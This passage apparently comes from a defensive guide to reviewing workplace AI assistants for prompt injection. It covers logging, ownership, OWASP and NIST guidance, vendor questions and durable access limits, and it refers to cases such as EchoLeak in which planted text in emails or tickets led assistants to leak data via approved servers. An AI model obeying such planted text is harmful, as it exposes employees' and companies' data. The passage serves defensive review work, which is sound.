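After an attack, an investigator has to work backwards from an odd answer or action to the text that caused it. The assistant's citations are not enough, since EchoLeak and the attack on Slack AI both kept the hostile text out of them. A useful log records the employee's question, every passage the software gave the model, who wrote each passage, which tools the assistant used and where it sent data.

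Investigators also need these records from the time of the attack, because the assistant may answer differently if asked the same question again. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop raised this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and logins may not record prompt injection.

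Products differ in what they let customers see. According to an Atlassian help page, nobody in a customer's organisation can see the questions employees ask Rovo's chat. This protects employees' privacy but would leave an investigator without the first piece of evidence. Claude Tag's network log is more useful for requests a person makes directly, because it names the Slack user and links to the conversation. Scheduled jobs are harder to trace. Pluto Security found that a job posting to Slack leaves no entry in that log, and that the job's record did not show who created it.

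Larkfield tested its logs with one of the markers. A colleague who did not know where the tester had planted it started from the assistant's answer and tried to trace the source. He found the employee's question within minutes but could not see which passages the model had received, because only the vendor kept that record. He guessed the right email by searching for the marker's wording, which would not work in a real attack if the answer did not repeat the attacker's words.

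### Steps 8 and 9: Assign an owner and decide what reopens the review

At Larkfield, one administrator runs the mail system, another runs the chat, and the support manager runs the support desk. Each could add a source or an exit without knowing what the others had done. So the company made one person responsible for the whole assistant, with authority to disconnect any of the three systems without waiting for a meeting.

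Smaller automations need owners too. A scheduled job in Claude Tag needs no approval and keeps running after its creator leaves the company. According to Pluto Security, it stops only when someone removes the creator from the channel. A company could add that removal to its offboarding checklist.

The owner repeats the affected steps when any of these things happens:

- The assistant gains a source, a tool or another way to send data out.
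- The vendor changes a default or replaces a setting.
- New people can write in an existing source, for example because the company has opened a shared channel or published a form.
- The company changes many employees' permissions at once or moves to a new version of the product.
- Someone reports a flaw in the assistant or in a service connected to it.
- Six months pass without any of the above.

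The August 2024 update that added files to Slack AI would have met the first condition, because it let the assistant read documents written by people with no account.

### How OWASP and NIST guidance compares

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first in its 2026 list of the ten greatest risks to applications built on language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's main advice is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. Steps 2 to 4 serve the same purpose.

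"Excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third. The term means that an assistant has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. OWASP recommends reducing all three. Larkfield's second assistant applies this recommendation to the support desk.

OWASP arranges its list by type of weakness, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* shows. A reviewer still has to work out who can write to each source the assistant uses. For example, OWASP recommends reducing misinformation by basing answers on authoritative, current sources. A support ticket is current, but the company has to rule out a stranger's ticket as an authoritative source for its own bank details.

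Prompt injection's first place in the OWASP ranking is also a judgement by security practitioners. Invicti (2026), a security company, notes that OWASP analysed real incidents for the first time for this edition. By number of incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to stop it, so that fewer successful attacks become public. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals seldom used the method. The demonstrations of what an outsider could do are a stronger reason for the review than the ranking is.

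In September, OWASP (2026) also took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce limits on agents while they run. Steve Wilson, who founded the top-ten list, said in the same announcement that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled".

#### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST's guidance will probably be more detailed, but the most relevant parts are not ready. Many organisations choose their safeguards from SP 800-53, a large NIST catalogue, and NIST is preparing selections from it for different kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned selections for assistants and for single agents. (US federal agencies have had to call all AI "super intelligence" since September 2026.) As of October, NIST had released only an outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or sorts data into categories.

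NIST has also published ten principles for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have as little access as possible, for a limited time, and its actions should be recorded where it cannot alter them. Its permissions should not depend on what it decides to try. These principles support steps 2 and 7 and favour hard limits over the model's judgement. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not yet meet all ten.

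In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of its new classification of attacks, which focuses on agents. The public can comment until December 18, so a company that adopts the draft's terms now may have to revise them.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. If an assistant follows a stranger's email, an adversary did direct it, so the theft would not count. The definition suits the guidance's main readers, who train and test advanced agents and want to know when an agent goes wrong by itself. But a company that copied it into its own incident plan would leave out every attack of the kind Larkfield was reviewing.

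### What a customer has to ask the vendor

Marker tests show whether text gets in, and a test server shows whether some data can get out. The customer cannot see what happens between the two, because the assistant runs on the vendor's computers. Larkfield sent its vendor six questions:

- Which passages did the model receive for a given answer, and how long do you keep that record?
- Does your software label text by its source, and does anything besides the model enforce the labels?
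- Which outside servers can the assistant or the employee's browser contact, and do any of them fetch other addresses on request?
- When you repair a flaw on your own servers, which routes into the assistant does the repair cover?
- How often did planted text succeed in your tests of this product, and how many attempts did the attackers have?
- How much notice will you give before you add a source or a tool, and how soon will you tell us about an attack?

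A vendor that promises only "layered protection" has answered none of these questions. Even a precise answer may be impossible to check. For example, Larkfield's tester could find out whether the assistant displayed an image from the company's own server, but not whether every server on the vendor's approved list was safe. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both used approved servers that nobody outside Microsoft had reason to suspect.

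Participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to cover some of this. ExecutiveGov lists audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents and commitments to preserve evidence. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that they wanted clear responsibilities when several vendors are involved, which is common. At Larkfield, an attack could begin in one company's support desk, pass through a second company's assistant and expose mail held by a third.

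A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms. A company with 500 employees will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract, but it can still use the vendor's answers. When the vendor would not say how often planted text succeeded, Larkfield assumed it always would and relied on limits it could test itself. Larkfield also kept the assistant away from its most sensitive mailboxes because the vendor would not provide records of what the model had read.

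### Are such reviews too slow for products that change every month?

A careful review might take a small company two weeks, and by then the vendor may have added a tool or changed a default. Between July and December 2026, Anthropic stopped excluding Claude Tag from channels shared with other companies and let administrators turn it on there. Written instructions also go out of date. Atlassian's *Rovo activation* describes one central switch for Rovo's AI features, while Menchaca (2025), an Atlassian employee, told a customer that administrators could turn AI off app by app. A reviewer who relied on the outdated instructions would look for a control that no longer existed.

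Most changes, however, require only part of the review. Larkfield's table of sources has five rows, and a new tool affects only the lists of actions and exits. A full run of the marker tests takes only around 42 minutes (seven positions, three questions for each, about two minutes per question), and a script could do much of it. Larkfield runs the tests on the first working day of each month.

If a vendor's changes arrive at random times, a company that tests monthly will discover each one about 15 days late on average. It can shorten this delay by testing weekly or, where the vendor allows it, by keeping new features off until someone has checked them. Some vendors don't allow this. Slackbot's new functions, for example, arrive automatically wherever Slackbot is on.

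Vendors can change an assistant without warning, before a company can review the change, so companies should favour limits that new features are unlikely to undo. A ban on one tool stops working when the vendor adds another that does the same job. The effect was similar when Rovo could still open web pages with its web search switched off. Limits on the data an assistant can access last longer. Even if Larkfield's support assistant gained several new ways to send data out next month, it could not leak an employee's mailbox unless someone gave it access to one.
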